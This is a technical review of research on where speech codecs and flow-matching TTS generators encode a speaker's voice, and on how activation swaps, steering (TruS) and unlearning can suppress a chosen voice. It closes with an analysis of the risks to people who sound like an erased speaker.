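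In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) examined where codec tokens encode the speaker's voice. They converted 720 recordings of 24 LibriSpeech speakers into tokens, averaged each recording's token vectors over time, and plotted the averages with t-SNE. SpeechTokenizer's first level barely separated the speakers, the fourth separated them clearly, and the last still did so, but with looser clusters. BigCodec has only one level, which has to carry both voice and words, and its plot also showed a cluster for each speaker, with some stray points. For SpeechTokenizer, an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the tokens reveal about the speaker, agreed with the plots.

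A developer can't remove a voice by discarding the fourth level. That level carries the voices of all speakers, and Sadok and colleagues found that the levels above the first also contain information about the words. A codec also has to reproduce whatever sound it receives. Even if the codec lost a level, the generator could learn to express the voice through the remaining ones.

### Moving the voice out of the tokens

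*21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) describes a codec that supplies the voice separately to keep it from drifting in live speech. An ordinary decoder processes live speech in short chunks and infers the speaker again from each one, which causes the drift. The 21Codec decoder instead receives a vector from ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker verifier, and applies it to every frame.

21Codec doesn't use residual quantisation. It describes each frame with eight numbers and rounds each number to one of four values, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 possible tokens. Two training methods discourage the encoder from putting the voice into them. One shifts the resonances of the input speech by a random factor and leaves the pitch alone, so that the timbre becomes an unreliable guide to the speaker. The other trains a classifier to guess the speaker from the tokens, and trains the encoder to make the classifier's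 guesses useless. If p is the classifier's distribution over speakers and u gives every speaker the same probability, the encoder minimises

KL(u ‖ p)

which is zero when the classifier has no idea who is speaking.

Lindevelt and colleagues compared 21Codec with a plain version that had the same architecture but no speaker vector and used neither of these training methods. When the codecs reproduced recordings of 80 new speakers, similarity to the original voice was 0.903 with 21Codec and 0.818 with the plain version. However, 21Codec also had a higher word error rate, at 9.5 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent. Removing the voice from the tokens probably removed some of the information about words too, although they stopped training after five days, before it had fully converged. The gain in similarity may also be overstated, because they measured it with ECAPA-TDNN, which also supplies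 the decoder's vector.

They then combined one person's tokens with another person's vector. The resulting speech had a similarity of 0.763 to the vector's speaker and 0.283 to the tokens' speaker, not far above the 0.191 for two different people. Twenty listeners mostly agreed, rating its similarity to the vector's speaker 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5 when both recordings were in the same language. Real recordings of the same person scored 3.89.

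The tokens still contain some information about the original speaker. A probe trained to identify the speaker among 41,481 people was right 5.14 per cent of the time, compared with 7.36 per cent for the plain codec and 0.002 per cent for random guessing. The decoder therefore mostly does not use speaker information that a classifier can still detect.

This design helps someone who wants their voice removed because the operator can check one vector before the decoder uses it. But the decoder can still produce the voice, and anyone running the codec on their own computer can supply the vector.

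### Time steps and layers in flow matching

A flow-matching generator runs the same network many times, so a voice can be located by step as well as by layer. *Time-Layer Adaptive Alignment for Speaker Similarity in Flow-Matching Based Zero-Shot TTS* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured both. The team used 500 recordings of 37 speakers, averaged each layer's activations over the length of the speech, and compared them with vectors from a speaker verifier. Their score, CKNNA, is high when the same recordings are close to each other in both sets of vectors. It rose along with the similarity of the cloned voices as training progressed.

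The score was highest in the first generation steps, when the input was nearly all noise. It also varied across layers and was especially low in the last ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the network establishes the speaker early and fills in detail later. That is plausible, but the score is a correlation. At the first step, the noise contains no speech, so the activations can reflect little except the reference and the text. The voice might stand out then simply because the activations contain less of everything else.

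Li and colleagues also trained the generator to match the verifier's vectors at several layers, with weights that depended on the time step. This raised similarity on an English test from 0.606 to 0.644, and a second verifier also measured an increase. The learned weights were highest in the early layers at late time steps, which they take as a sign that those layers matter most for identity at those steps. The weights seem to conflict with the finding about early steps, but they add up to 1 across the layers at each time step, so they can't show that one step matters more than another. Training also tends to put weight on layers where the match is easy, whether or not those layers determine the voice.

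Changing a single step gives stronger evidence. *Guidance at Pure Noise Erodes Speaker Similarity in Few-Step Token-Conditioned Flow-Matching TTS* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studies four generators in which a language model writes tokens for the content and a flow-matching network turns them into sound in the reference voice. Developers speed these generators up by cutting the number of flow-matching steps from ten or more to two. This preserves the words but makes the voice less similar to the reference.

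Most of the loss comes from using classifier-free guidance in the first step. At that point the network sees only the noise x₀, so the best it can do is aim for the average result. Let m be the average result given the tokens and the reference, and m₀ the average without them. The guided velocity is

(1 + α)(m − x₀) − α(m₀ − x₀) = m − x₀ + α(m − m₀)

A first step of length h therefore moves the sample by an extra hα(m − m₀). This term doesn't depend on the noise, so guidance shifts every sample in the same direction by the same amount. On the schedule that most of these generators use, h is 0.29 with two steps and about 0.01 with ten, so the shift is about 25 times as large with two steps.

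In these four generators, the first step helps determine who is speaking. On one of them, CosyVoice 2, similarity fell from 0.743 with ten steps to 0.685 with two, and switching off guidance in the first step alone brought it back to 0.737. Guiding only the first step was worse than using no guidance. When Lee and Choi added up to 15 more steps after the shift, the shift remained, and it pointed partly towards other people's voices.

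F5-TTS, which works directly from text, behaved differently. Its first steps must also set the timing of each word, and removing early guidance raised the word error rate from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent in an eight-step run. The effect on similarity was mixed. VoiceBox receives the timing of each speech sound in advance, so it may behave more like CosyVoice 2, but Lee and Choi didn't test it. A developer who wants to change the voice by intervening in the early steps would have to check each generator to see how this affects the words.

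### Swapping speakers inside VoxCPM2

The most direct comparison of reading and changing a voice comes from Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*. They used VoxCPM2, a generator with two billion parameters whose developers trained it on more than two million hours of speech and released the weights. According to the *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), it generates speech as follows:

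1. An encoder turns the reference recording into a sequence of patches, each covering 160 milliseconds. The software places these before the text.
2. A 28-layer language model processes the sequence, and the software rounds its output to a coarse grid.
3. A second network with eight layers restores the acoustic detail that the rounding lost.
4. A flow-matching network generates the next patch of speech. It receives the outputs of the two previous networks at the last position in the sequence, along with the patch before the new one.
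5. The software adds the new patch to the sequence and repeats the process.

Both language models use attention, which lets each position draw on the positions before it. Attention carries the voice from the reference patches to the last position, which passes it to the flow-matching network.

Zheng and colleagues studied the eight-layer network, with layers numbered 0 to 7, using 30 English speakers from LibriTTS-R, a cleaned-up version of LibriTTS. For the reading test, they trained linear probes to identify the speaker from the activations, using 300 recordings kept out of the swapping test. At the positions of the reference recording, the probes' accuracy was between 94.7 and 97.3 per cent at all six layers tested.

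For the swapping test, they formed 60 pairs of a source speaker A and a target speaker B, and generated two texts three times each for every pair. They ran the network once with A's reference and once with B's, and recorded the activations h_A and h_B. They then ran it with A's reference again and changed the activations at one layer to

h_A + (h_B − h_A)

which is simply h_B, after adjusting for the different lengths of the clips. If that layer controls the voice, the output should sound like B although the user supplied a recording of A.

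Any large change to the activations might disturb A's voice, so Zheng and colleagues also tried changes of the same total size in random directions, in directions at right angles to h_B − h_A, and at other positions. They counted a pair as successful if the output moved towards B and ended up closer to B than to A.

| Layer | Probe accuracy, reference positions (%) | Gain in similarity to B | Successful pairs out of 60 | Probe accuracy, last position (%) | Gain in similarity to B | Successful pairs out of 60 |
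|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7 | 0.326 | 60 | 63.7 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 3 | 96.3 | 0.227 | 52 | 90.0 | 0.038 | 4 |
| 7 | 97.0 | 0.000 | 0 | 93.3 | 0.042 | 7 |

In this table, swapping the reference activations works best at layer 0, where the probe is least accurate. A developer who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have picked layer 7, where swapping has no effect.

The swap at layer 0 raised the average similarity to B from 0.141 to 0.467 and lowered similarity to A from 0.640 to 0.173. If a proper clone of B would score about as high as the clone of A did, the swap moved the voice about two thirds of the way to B. Part of the shortfall may come from the 28-layer language model, which had still processed A's recording and passed its output to the flow-matching network. The swap didn't raise the word error rate.

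The direction of the change mattered greatly. At layer 0, changes at right angles to h_B − h_A lowered similarity to A by 0.195, but they also slightly lowered similarity to B and didn't make the voice like anyone else's in particular. No change in another direction or at another position succeeded for more than one of the 60 pairs.

Zheng and colleagues checked the result with a second verifier, CAM++, and the swap succeeded for 55 pairs at layer 0, 43 at layer 3 and none at layer 7. They also compared the output with other recordings of all 30 speakers. At layer 0, B was the closest match for 46 of the 60 pairs, so the swap usually transferred the person's voice and not just the sound of one clip.

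Listeners heard the difference less reliably. They listened to another recording of B and chose which of two outputs sounded more like it. They preferred the layer 0 swap to a change at right angles in 72 per cent of 300 trials, and to the layer 7 swap in 76 per cent, with ties counted against the layer 0 swap. The layer 7 swap left A's voice unchanged, so in about a quarter of the trials the layer 0 swap sounded no closer to B than A's own voice did.

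### Why the last layers had no effect

The zero at layer 7 follows almost entirely from the network's architecture and could have been predicted from it. The flow-matching network uses only the last position, and no layer after layer 7 can carry information there from the reference positions. For later patches, the software reuses stored attention data computed before the swap. The probe could identify the speaker from the activations at the reference positions, but nothing downstream used them, so the zero is a good counterexample to choosing a layer by probe accuracy.

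Swapping at layer 5 is a more informative test, because two later layers could still carry the change to the last position. Zheng and colleagues tried it on 25 of the pairs, and none succeeded, probably because most of the information about A had already reached the last position. By layer 3, a probe could identify the speaker from that position in 90 per cent of cases. The stored attention data for layers 0 to 5 also still came from A's recording, so when the network generated later patches, only the last two layers had any data from B, compared with seven of the eight after a swap at layer 0.

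Changing the last position at layer 7 succeeded for only seven pairs and raised the word error rate by almost ten percentage points, even though that position feeds directly into the flow-matching network and a probe can identify the speaker there 93 per cent of the time. Two features of the test may explain much of this. Zheng and colleagues made the change once, before the first patch, so at layer 7 it directly affected only 160 milliseconds of speech. They also gave it the same total size as the change to the whole reference recording. A five-second recording has about 31 patches, so if the activations differed by similar amounts everywhere, the change at the last position was √31, or about 5.6, times as large as the natural difference, which could garble the words by itself. Repeating a change of natural size at every patch would be a fairer test of how much the last position controls.

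### A second entrance in dots.tts

Zheng and colleagues repeated the swaps on dots.tts, another generator with two billion parameters, and no pair succeeded at any layer. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) explains that the speaker verifier CAM++ encodes the voice in the reference recording as a vector, which goes to the flow-matching network without passing through the language model. The language model receives only a summary of the audio that leaves out most acoustic detail, and its developers observed that training pushed it towards representing content rather than sound.

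The table compares swaps at three of the language model's 28 layers with random changes of the same size.

| Layer | Change in similarity to A | Change in similarity to B | Word error rate, swap (%) | Word error rate, random change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.197 | −0.020 | 47.5 | 8.9 |
| 14 | −0.187 | −0.004 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| 27 | −0.046 | −0.001 | 23.1 | 6.8 |

The swaps at the first two layers made the output clearly less like A, but no more like B, and they ruined many of the words. One likely reason is that A's and B's clips contain different words, so the difference between their activations includes content as well as voice. In a network that mainly represents content, the swap would mostly transfer content.

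When Zheng and colleagues switched off the separate speaker vector, similarity to A fell from 0.849 to 0.006, so the voice depends on that vector. They didn't replace A's vector with B's, so the test doesn't quite show that the vector can bring in a chosen voice. The score of 0.006 is also unusually low. In the VoxCPM2 experiment, the same verifier gave an average of 0.141 for two different speakers, so the output here may not have been ordinary speech. They don't report a word error rate for this test. However, the developers withheld the vector in half of the training cases, so the network should be able to speak without it.

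Some generators take in the reference voice at even more points. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026) has three independent switches that control whether the reference audio reaches its language model, its flow-matching decoder, and the small network that generates each patch. Removing a voice from only one of these components would leave the other two able to supply it.

### Reading a property and controlling it

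A simple model shows how a probe can succeed where a swap fails. Suppose two places in a network, h₁ and h₂, both contain the number s that identifies the speaker, and the voice of the output is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

A probe reads s perfectly from either h₁ or h₂, because its reading doesn't depend on the weights w₁ and w₂. If a researcher replaces s with s′ in h₁ only, the output changes by w₁(s′ − s). With w₁ = 0, the output doesn't change, as happened at the reference positions of layer 7. With w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, which resembles layer 5, the output changes by only a fifth of s′ − s, because h₂ still supplies the old voice.

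Zheng and colleagues distinguish three properties of a place in a network. Decodability means a probe can identify the speaker from the activations there. Leverage means changing those activations changes the speech in some way. Specificity means the change moves the voice towards the intended person. The language model in dots.tts had leverage without specificity, since the swaps damaged A's voice and the words but never produced B's voice. The same distinctions apply when searching for musical styles among a model's internal features, because a feature that is active during jazz may not cause the model to generate jazz.

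A probe can also succeed by using a very small part of the activations. For example, an activation might contain two numbers, one that varies with the speech sounds and has a variance of 100, and one that varies with the speaker and has a variance of 0.01. If the second number contains no noise, a probe can identify the speaker perfectly from it, even though it accounts for only about 0.01 per cent of the total variance.

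Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found a milder version of this in wav2vec2, a network that analyses speech. A probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. They then predicted the activations from the speaker, the speech sounds and acoustic measurements such as pitch. Leaving out the speaker increased the error less than leaving out either of the others, so the speaker contributed least to the prediction despite being easy to identify.

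As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, this reverse method doesn't show what controls the output either. Later layers might amplify a small part of the activations or discard a large one. Testing for control requires changing the activations and measuring the output.

### Why methods from language models may not transfer

Much of the work on editing networks has been done on language models. Researchers find where the network represents a fact or concept, then change the weights or activations there. If a prompt only asks for the capital of France, the model has to get the answer from its weights, so suppressing the fact where the network retrieves it can be enough. In voice cloning, the user supplies the voice with the request, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its weights.

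The voice also re-enters during generation. VoxCPM2 uses the reference patches again for every new patch of speech, and its flow-matching network receives the previous patch, which already contains the voice. Both can counteract a change made only once. A developer could instead change the activations at every step, or intervene before the network stores anything about the reference. The swap at layer 0 probably worked well because it was close to the second approach.

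In an ordinary language model, everything the user supplies enters as tokens at the first layer. Changing every position at one layer therefore affects everything later layers receive from the layer below, although stored data from earlier positions can complicate this. In a generator like dots.tts, the speaker vector bypasses the language model completely, so no layer of that model offers the same control. A search of all 28 layers with tools for finding concepts in language models could therefore miss the main route for the voice.

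Words are also easier to isolate than voices. They come from a fixed vocabulary, so a researcher can write two prompts that differ only in one name. Two recordings of different people usually differ in words, mood, microphone and room as well as voice. The difference between their activations reflects all of these, so removing it may remove more than the voice. Averaging over many recordings of each person should reduce this problem, but a person who asks for removal may have supplied only a few.

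Architecture also matters when the target is a word rather than a voice. *SpeechSplice* (Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues, 2026) corrected mispronounced words in speech generators by replacing a word's activations with those for its intended reading. In the main generator studied, listeners heard the intended word in at least 98.6 per cent of judgments. Across ten generators, the method worked more often when a separate encoder processed the text and the speech network read its output through cross-attention than when text and speech shared one sequence. In the shared-sequence generators, Kurihara and colleagues made the replacement just before the last layer, so only one layer could use it. This late replacement may explain some of the failures, as it does in VoxCPM2.

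Removing voice A is easier in one way than swapping it for voice B, because the output only has to stop sounding like A. By that standard, even the changes at right angles in VoxCPM2 made some progress, though similarity to A stayed at about 0.45. Removal is harder in another way, because Zheng and colleagues knew that the reference came from A, whereas a generator with an erased speaker has to recognise that speaker's recordings and leave everyone else's alone.

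A late layer might still be useful for recognising the speaker, even if changing it does not control the voice. A developer could use a probe there to identify an erased speaker, then rerun the request with a change at an early layer. However, the 97 per cent accuracy is for choosing among 30 known people, and a public service would have to pick out a few erased speakers among thousands of strangers. Nobody has tested this combination on VoxCPM2.

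F5-TTS, the generator that Lee and colleagues steered away from individual speakers' voices, has fewer places where a voice can enter. It has no language model and no separate speaker vector. It receives the reference recording only as part of the spectrogram, but does so again at every generation step.

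## Suppressing a voice by steering activations in F5-TTS

A method that suppresses a voice in F5-TTS by changing activations has to keep changing them as the model generates speech. Lee and colleagues do this with TruS, which leaves the weights unchanged and needs only one clip of the person. TruS moved the output about a third of the way from the erased voice to a stranger's. This required identifying which reference recordings came from erased speakers.

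### A direction away from the average speaker

F5-TTS has 22 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. TruS changes the output of the feed-forward parts. Lee and colleagues chose them because earlier research found speaker information in the feed-forward parts of speech-analysis networks. That research doesn't show that changing feed-forward outputs in a generator controls the voice.

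Before any requests arrive, the software runs F5-TTS on one recording from each of 30 retained speakers. It averages their activations separately for every layer and generation step:

P = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X₃₀) / 30

P represents an average speaker. When someone submits a clip of an erased speaker, the software takes the activation X at the same layer and step and computes

S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

This is a vector of length 1 that points from the average speaker towards the erased one.

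S also picks up the words, room and mood of the erased speaker's clip, because that single clip is compared with an average over the retained speakers. It includes accent too. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) uses similar steering to change a cloned voice's accent while keeping its timbre. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they average recordings of different lengths, or whether S is the same for the whole clip. If S varies from frame to frame, it will pick up more of the words.

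### Choosing layers and steps

TruS steers only where the erased speaker's activations differ most from the average:

1. The software computes the cosine similarity between X and P at every layer and step.
2. It averages these similarities over the steps, which gives one number per layer.
3. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the layers' numbers and sets a threshold, τ = μ + kσ.
4. It steers the layers whose number is below τ, but only at the steps where the similarity is below that layer's own average.

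Suppose a network has four layers with averages of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their mean μ is 0.75 and their standard deviation σ is about 0.11. With k = −1 the threshold is 0.64, and TruS steers one layer. With k = 0 it steers two, and with k = 1 it steers three. Lee and colleagues write that a larger k selects fewer layers, but under their rule it selects more. Their main setting, k = 1, always selects at least half of the layers, and would select about 18 of the 22 if the averages followed a bell curve. TruS therefore steers most layers and leaves out the few where the speaker is closest to average.

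The rule also requires extra computation. The threshold depends on the similarities at all the steps, so the software needs them before it can steer the first step. That seems to require running the generator once without steering for each new clip. Lee and colleagues list zero hours of training but don't report how long generation takes.

### Why a strength of 1.2 reverses the component

At the chosen layers and steps, the software replaces X with

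X − α(X · S)S

where X · S is the component of X along S and α is the steering strength. Lee and colleagues describe this as removing the part of the activation that lies along the identity direction. That is true for α = 1, but they used α = 1.2. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, with P = (4, 2) and X = (7, 6).

1. The difference X − P is (3, 4), which has length 5, so S = (0.6, 0.8).
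2. The component of X along S is 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9.
3. With a strength of 1, the software subtracts 9 × S = (5.4, 7.2). This leaves (1.6, −1.2), whose component along S is 0.
4. With a strength of 1.2, it subtracts 10.8 × S = (6.48, 8.64). This leaves (0.52, −2.64), whose component along S is −1.8.

The new component is (1 − α) times the old one, so a strength of α = 1.2 reverses the old component and shrinks it to a fifth of its size.

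The formula also measures the component along S from zero, not from the average speaker. In the example, the average speaker's component is 4, so a strength of only 5/9, or 0.56, would move X to the average. A strength of 1.2 leaves X 5.8 units from the average on the far side, further away than it started. Real activations may overshoot less. If the average speaker has almost no component along S, a strength of 1 returns X to the average, and 1.2 overshoots by a fifth of the original distance. Lee and colleagues don't report the average speaker's component, and they give results only for a strength of 1.2, which they chose by experiment.

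Overshooting may be useful if the erased voice also reaches the output by other routes, because it could partly offset their effect. But the result is still a transformation of the erased voice. Kim and colleagues wanted the substitute voice to vary so that nobody could trace it back, and in TruS only the starting noise could provide a new voice for each request.

Anyone repeating the experiment also needs to know which runs TruS steers when guidance is used. Chen and colleagues use a guidance strength of 2 by default, so the final velocity is three times the output of the run with the reference and text minus twice the output of the run without them. Steering only the run with the reference would triple the effect of any change in its output, and steering both runs would cancel some of that effect. Lee and colleagues don't specify in their paper which runs they steered, but they have released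 their code.

### Ten seen speakers and ten unseen ones

Lee and colleagues tested TruS on ten speakers from Emilia, the collection of everyday recordings that Chen and colleagues used to train F5-TTS. They then tested it on ten LibriSpeech speakers who were not in the training data.

| Erased speakers | Similarity, F5-TTS | Similarity, TruS | Word error rate, F5-TTS (%) | Word error rate, TruS (%) |
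|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen (Emilia) | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| Unseen (LibriSpeech) | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03 | 3.26 |

Similarity fell by 0.18 in both groups, which fits the earlier evidence that the voice comes from the clip. Word errors increased only for unseen speakers, by about one per 80 words.

The choice of layers and of retained speakers affects these scores. The main setting is in both halves of the table below.

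| Setting | Similarity, seen | Word error rate, seen (%) | Similarity, unseen | Word error rate, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold μ − σ | 0.567 | 3.51 | 0.551 | 2.30 |
| Threshold μ | 0.538 | 3.35 | 0.494 | 2.81 |
| Threshold μ + σ (main setting) | 0.477 | 3.25 | 0.488 | 3.26 |
| All layers | 0.462 | 3.71 | 0.491 | 3.12 |
| Average of 10 retained speakers | 0.535 | 3.81 | 0.532 | 3.04 |
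| Average of 30 (main setting) | 0.477 | 3.25 | 0.488 | 3.26 |
| Average of 50 | 0.525 | 3.71 | 0.484 | 2.35 |

For seen speakers, steering more layers gave lower similarity. For unseen speakers, the threshold μ did almost as well as μ + σ and caused fewer word errors. Since Lee and colleagues expect most requests to come from unseen speakers, μ might be the better default.

Oddly, averaging over 50 retained speakers instead of 30 raised similarity to the seen speakers from 0.477 to 0.525, even though the larger average should be a better estimate. For unseen speakers, 50 worked slightly better than 30 and removed most of the extra word errors. The most likely explanation is that similarity varies by about 0.05 depending on which people are in the average. Lee and colleagues chose 30 because it did best on the seen speakers and report their main result on those same speakers, so 0.477 probably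 overstates the suppression somewhat.

### How much of the voice remains

Lee and colleagues don't report what two strangers would score on their verifier. Kim and colleagues' average of 0.09 comes from WavLM-TDCNN, whereas Lee and colleagues cite a different verifier, ECAPA-TDNN. Lee and colleagues may have used a WavLM verifier after all. Chen and colleagues used one, and their average for F5-TTS's clones of audiobook readers was 0.66, close to Lee and colleagues' 0.668, but similar averages are only weak evidence that the verifiers were the same.

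The conclusion doesn't depend much on which verifier Lee and colleagues used. With ECAPA-TDNN, different speakers averaged 0.141 in Zheng and colleagues' VoxCPM2 test and 0.191 in the 21Codec study. Lee and colleagues' own verifier gave 0.106 for an F5-TTS model that had largely stopped copying voices, so low scores are possible on their scale too. If different speakers score anywhere between 0.09 and 0.19, TruS moved the erased voices 31 to 39 per cent of the way to a different voice. In the study of successive removals from VoiceBox, Kim, Kang and colleagues counted a retained voice as lost only if it scored below 0.46. If the verifiers agree, TruS's erased voices, at 0.48, would still count as copied by that standard. Lee and colleagues ran no listening test, so it isn't known whether speech with that score would fool someone who knows the speaker.

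So much of the voice may remain partly because F5-TTS repeatedly uses the reference recording during generation. Chen and colleagues mixed noise with some of one person's speech, started generation from that mixture a tenth of the way through, and supplied another person's recording as the reference. With F5-TTS's usual schedule, which takes more of its steps early on, the reference voice replaced the first person's voice. Each step that TruS leaves unsteered could similarly pull the output back towards the erased voice. The voice may also pass through the attention parts of the model, which TruS doesn't change. That would explain why steering all the layers did little better than steering most of them.

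It is also unclear how much the direction S matters. Lee and colleagues take the small change in word errors for seen speakers as direct evidence that TruS adjusts identity rather than just disturbing the network. They didn't try changes of the same size in random directions, which would test this properly. Zheng and colleagues did, and the result depended on the generator. Unrelated changes at the first layer they edited lowered similarity to the original speaker by almost 0.2 in VoxCPM2, about as much as TruS did in F5-TTS, but by only 0.03 in dots.tts.

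### TruS needs to recognise the speaker first

TruS acts only when the software has matched the reference recording to an erased speaker. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the system would check incoming recordings against a pool of speaker vectors, one for each person who has opted out. They don't specify how close a match has to be. Their experiments don't test the matching either, because they assigned every clip to the right group in advance.

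TruS therefore leaves retained voices unchanged by design. Lee and colleagues report a similarity of 0.678 and a word error rate of 1.95 per cent for retained speakers, but these are the original model's scores, copied into TruS's row of the table. In use, an impersonator would get an ordinary clone if the system missed a match, and a false match would distort the voice of someone who never asked for removal. How often each error happens depends on the threshold and on how many people sound alike.

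Once the software has recognised an erased speaker, it could refuse the request or swap in somebody else's recording instead of steering. The perfect filter in Trachu and colleagues' StyleTTS2 experiments swaps the recording, and none of the erased voice gets through. Steering removes much less of the voice, but its advantage, according to Lee and colleagues, is that it keeps qualities such as emotion.

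The test used ten speakers from CREMA-D, a collection of actors performing emotional speech, with 30 generated utterances each. A separate network, emotion2vec, was used to compare the emotion in the output with that in the reference. Emotional similarity fell only slightly, from 0.732 to 0.723, while speaker similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131.

This is a poor test because F5-TTS barely copied the actors' voices even without steering, at least according to the verifier. TruS lowered speaker similarity by only 0.086, less than half as much as in the other experiments, so it might harm emotion more when the model copies a voice more closely. Lee and colleagues also don't report the emotional similarity of unrelated clips. If those scored about 0.7, 0.723 would mean very little. A comparison with swapped reference recordings would show whether steering preserves any emotion that a simple filter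 loses.

### Protection that lasts while the provider runs the model

TruS doesn't change F5-TTS's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can skip the steering and clone any voice on the provider's list. It protects people only when the model runs on a service that doesn't give users access to its weights.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the provider can act on a request immediately and undo it if the person changes their mind. It also prevents requests from interfering with each other as they did in VoiceBox, where removing a second speaker brought back the first. Lee and colleagues claim this last advantage without testing it, but it follows from the design. As the list of suppressed speakers grows, the difficulty shifts to recognising who is on it.

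### Teacher-guided unlearning did much worse on F5-TTS

Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Kim and colleagues' two retraining methods on F5-TTS, using the released code. The retained speakers in the table come from LibriSpeech, and the hours are for two GPUs.

| Method | Similarity, erased | Similarity, retained | Word error rate, erased (%) | Word error rate, retained (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
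| F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36 | 1.95 | – |
| Sample-guided | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70 | 2.12 | 48 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03 | 2.21 | 430 |
| TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 (copied) | 3.25 | 1.95 (copied) | 0 |

On VoiceBox, teacher-guided unlearning had reduced similarity to erased speakers to 0.169 and left retained voices nearly intact. On F5-TTS it only reduced it to 0.510, and similarity to retained speakers fell by 19 per cent. TruS did better on erased speakers by 0.033, but changing which retained speakers go into the average has a larger effect than that, and with 10 or 50 of them TruS would have come second.

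F5-TTS scored 0.021 higher on retained speakers than on erased ones before training, and 0.039 higher after teacher-guided unlearning. The comparison is rough because the two groups come from different collections, but the model seems to have barely learned to distinguish between them. Instead, it learned to follow every reference recording less closely, and the sample-guided model did so to a greater degree.

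Part of the reason may be that Emilia's recordings vary far more in room, microphone and mood than the audiobook readings Kim and colleagues used to train VoiceBox. This variation probably makes it harder to learn what ten particular people sound like.

In VoiceBox, the teacher's recording matches the timing of the erased speaker's clip. F5-TTS doesn't receive that timing, so its teacher may place a word slightly earlier or later. The student may then have to repeat part of a word or skip one where the blanked stretch begins, which could also help account for the rise in word errors from 3.36 to 4.03 per cent. The timing mismatch explains the remaining similarity less well, because F5-TTS training blanks at least 70 per cent of each recording, so these joins are a small part of what the student learns from. A lack of suitable targets is also an unlikely cause of the similarity, since Chen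 and colleagues trained F5-TTS to speak without a reference as well.

Strong guidance could have made the result look worse. Kim and colleagues used a strength of 0.7, and raising it to 1.0 slightly increased similarity to the erased speakers, from 0.169 to 0.187. At F5-TTS's default of 2, any remaining influence of the clip would affect the output more. But stronger guidance should also have helped the model copy retained speakers, and the scores for those speakers fell.

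Too little training seems a less likely explanation. Lee and colleagues don't give the number of steps, but 10,000 were enough to reach 0.184 on the VoiceBox model trained on LibriTTS. In Kim and colleagues' main run, the erased voices disappeared first and the retained ones recovered later, so stopping early should have left a low score for erased speakers, not 0.510. Giving the erased speakers too little weight in the loss wouldn't explain the result by itself either, because that should have protected the retained voices.

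Lee and colleagues also had more reason to tune TruS than a rival method. They compared several settings for TruS but report no such comparison for teacher-guided unlearning, which would have been hard to tune at 430 hours a run. Their single attempt shows that the 0.169 from VoiceBox may not carry over to other generators, even with the original code, but it doesn't show that teacher-guided unlearning can't work on F5-TTS. Generating speech from the retrained F5-TTS at several guidance strengths would be an easy next check because it requires no further training.

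## What happens to people who sound like the erased speaker

Any method that removes one voice and keeps the rest has to separate the erased speaker's recordings from everyone else's. People sound different when they are tired, ill or on the phone, so the method has to cover a range of sounds for each erased voice. That range may also include the voice of a sister, an impressionist or a stranger. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, a quarter of the pairs of clips from the same person had a similarity below 0.57. A range narrow enough to exclude every sound-alike would therefore miss some recordings of the erased speaker.

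### The similar-speaker test on VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues tested whether removing ten speakers from VoiceBox harmed people who sound like them. They used LibriSpeech clips as references if they had a similarity above 0.40 to at least one clip of an erased speaker.

| Model | Similarity, all retained clips | Similarity, clips resembling an erased speaker | Word error rate, clips resembling an erased speaker (%) |
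|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.649 | 0.637 | 4.96 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.631 | 0.622 | 4.70 |
| Sample-guided | 0.523 | 0.411 | 5.70 |
| Negative gradient | 0.437 | 0.393 | 6.67 |
| Selective KL | 0.408 | 0.316 | 8.78 |

Teacher-guided unlearning lowered similarity by 0.015 on clips of retained speakers who closely resemble an erased one, about the same as the 0.018 drop for retained clips in general. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method preserves even these speakers.

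The other methods lowered similarity by 0.226 to 0.321, but much of that loss is unrelated to sounding like an erased speaker. Sample-guided unlearning lowered similarity by an average of 0.126 across retained clips, so the resemblance accounts for at most another 0.100. The extra loss was 0.080 with selective KL and 0.032 with negative gradient. Even this extra loss may have another cause, because the selected clips seem to be difficult. The original model's word error rate on them was more than twice its usual 2.1 per cent.

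The test hardly covers the closest voices. A score of 0.40 is just over halfway between the average for two strangers (0.09) and the average for two clips of the same person (0.66). A twin or a good impressionist would presumably score much closer to 0.66. Each clip also needed only one match above 0.40 among the clips of ten people, and a similar microphone or room could have produced that match. LibriSpeech's clean test set has only 40 speakers, too few to expect two who sound almost identical.

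Kim and colleagues also compared each retained clip's highest similarity to any erased speaker's clip with how closely the teacher-guided model copied the retained clip's voice. The correlation was 0.14, with a p-value of 0.0003, which implies about 650 clips. They interpret this to mean that how well the model copies a voice is largely independent of how much it resembles the erased speakers' voices. They argue that the correlation would have been strongly negative if the model had treated retained speakers as erased ones.

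That argument works only if copying gets steadily worse as resemblance increases. A model could instead fail on just the few closest clips. Suppose it replaces the voice in the closest 1 per cent of clips, which are 2.5 standard deviations above average in resemblance, and their copying scores drop by 4.5 standard deviations. The correlation falls by only about 0.01 × 2.5 × 4.5, or 0.11. A better test would measure how far each clip's score fell below its score with the original model, and would examine the closest voices separately.

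### False matches in a large population

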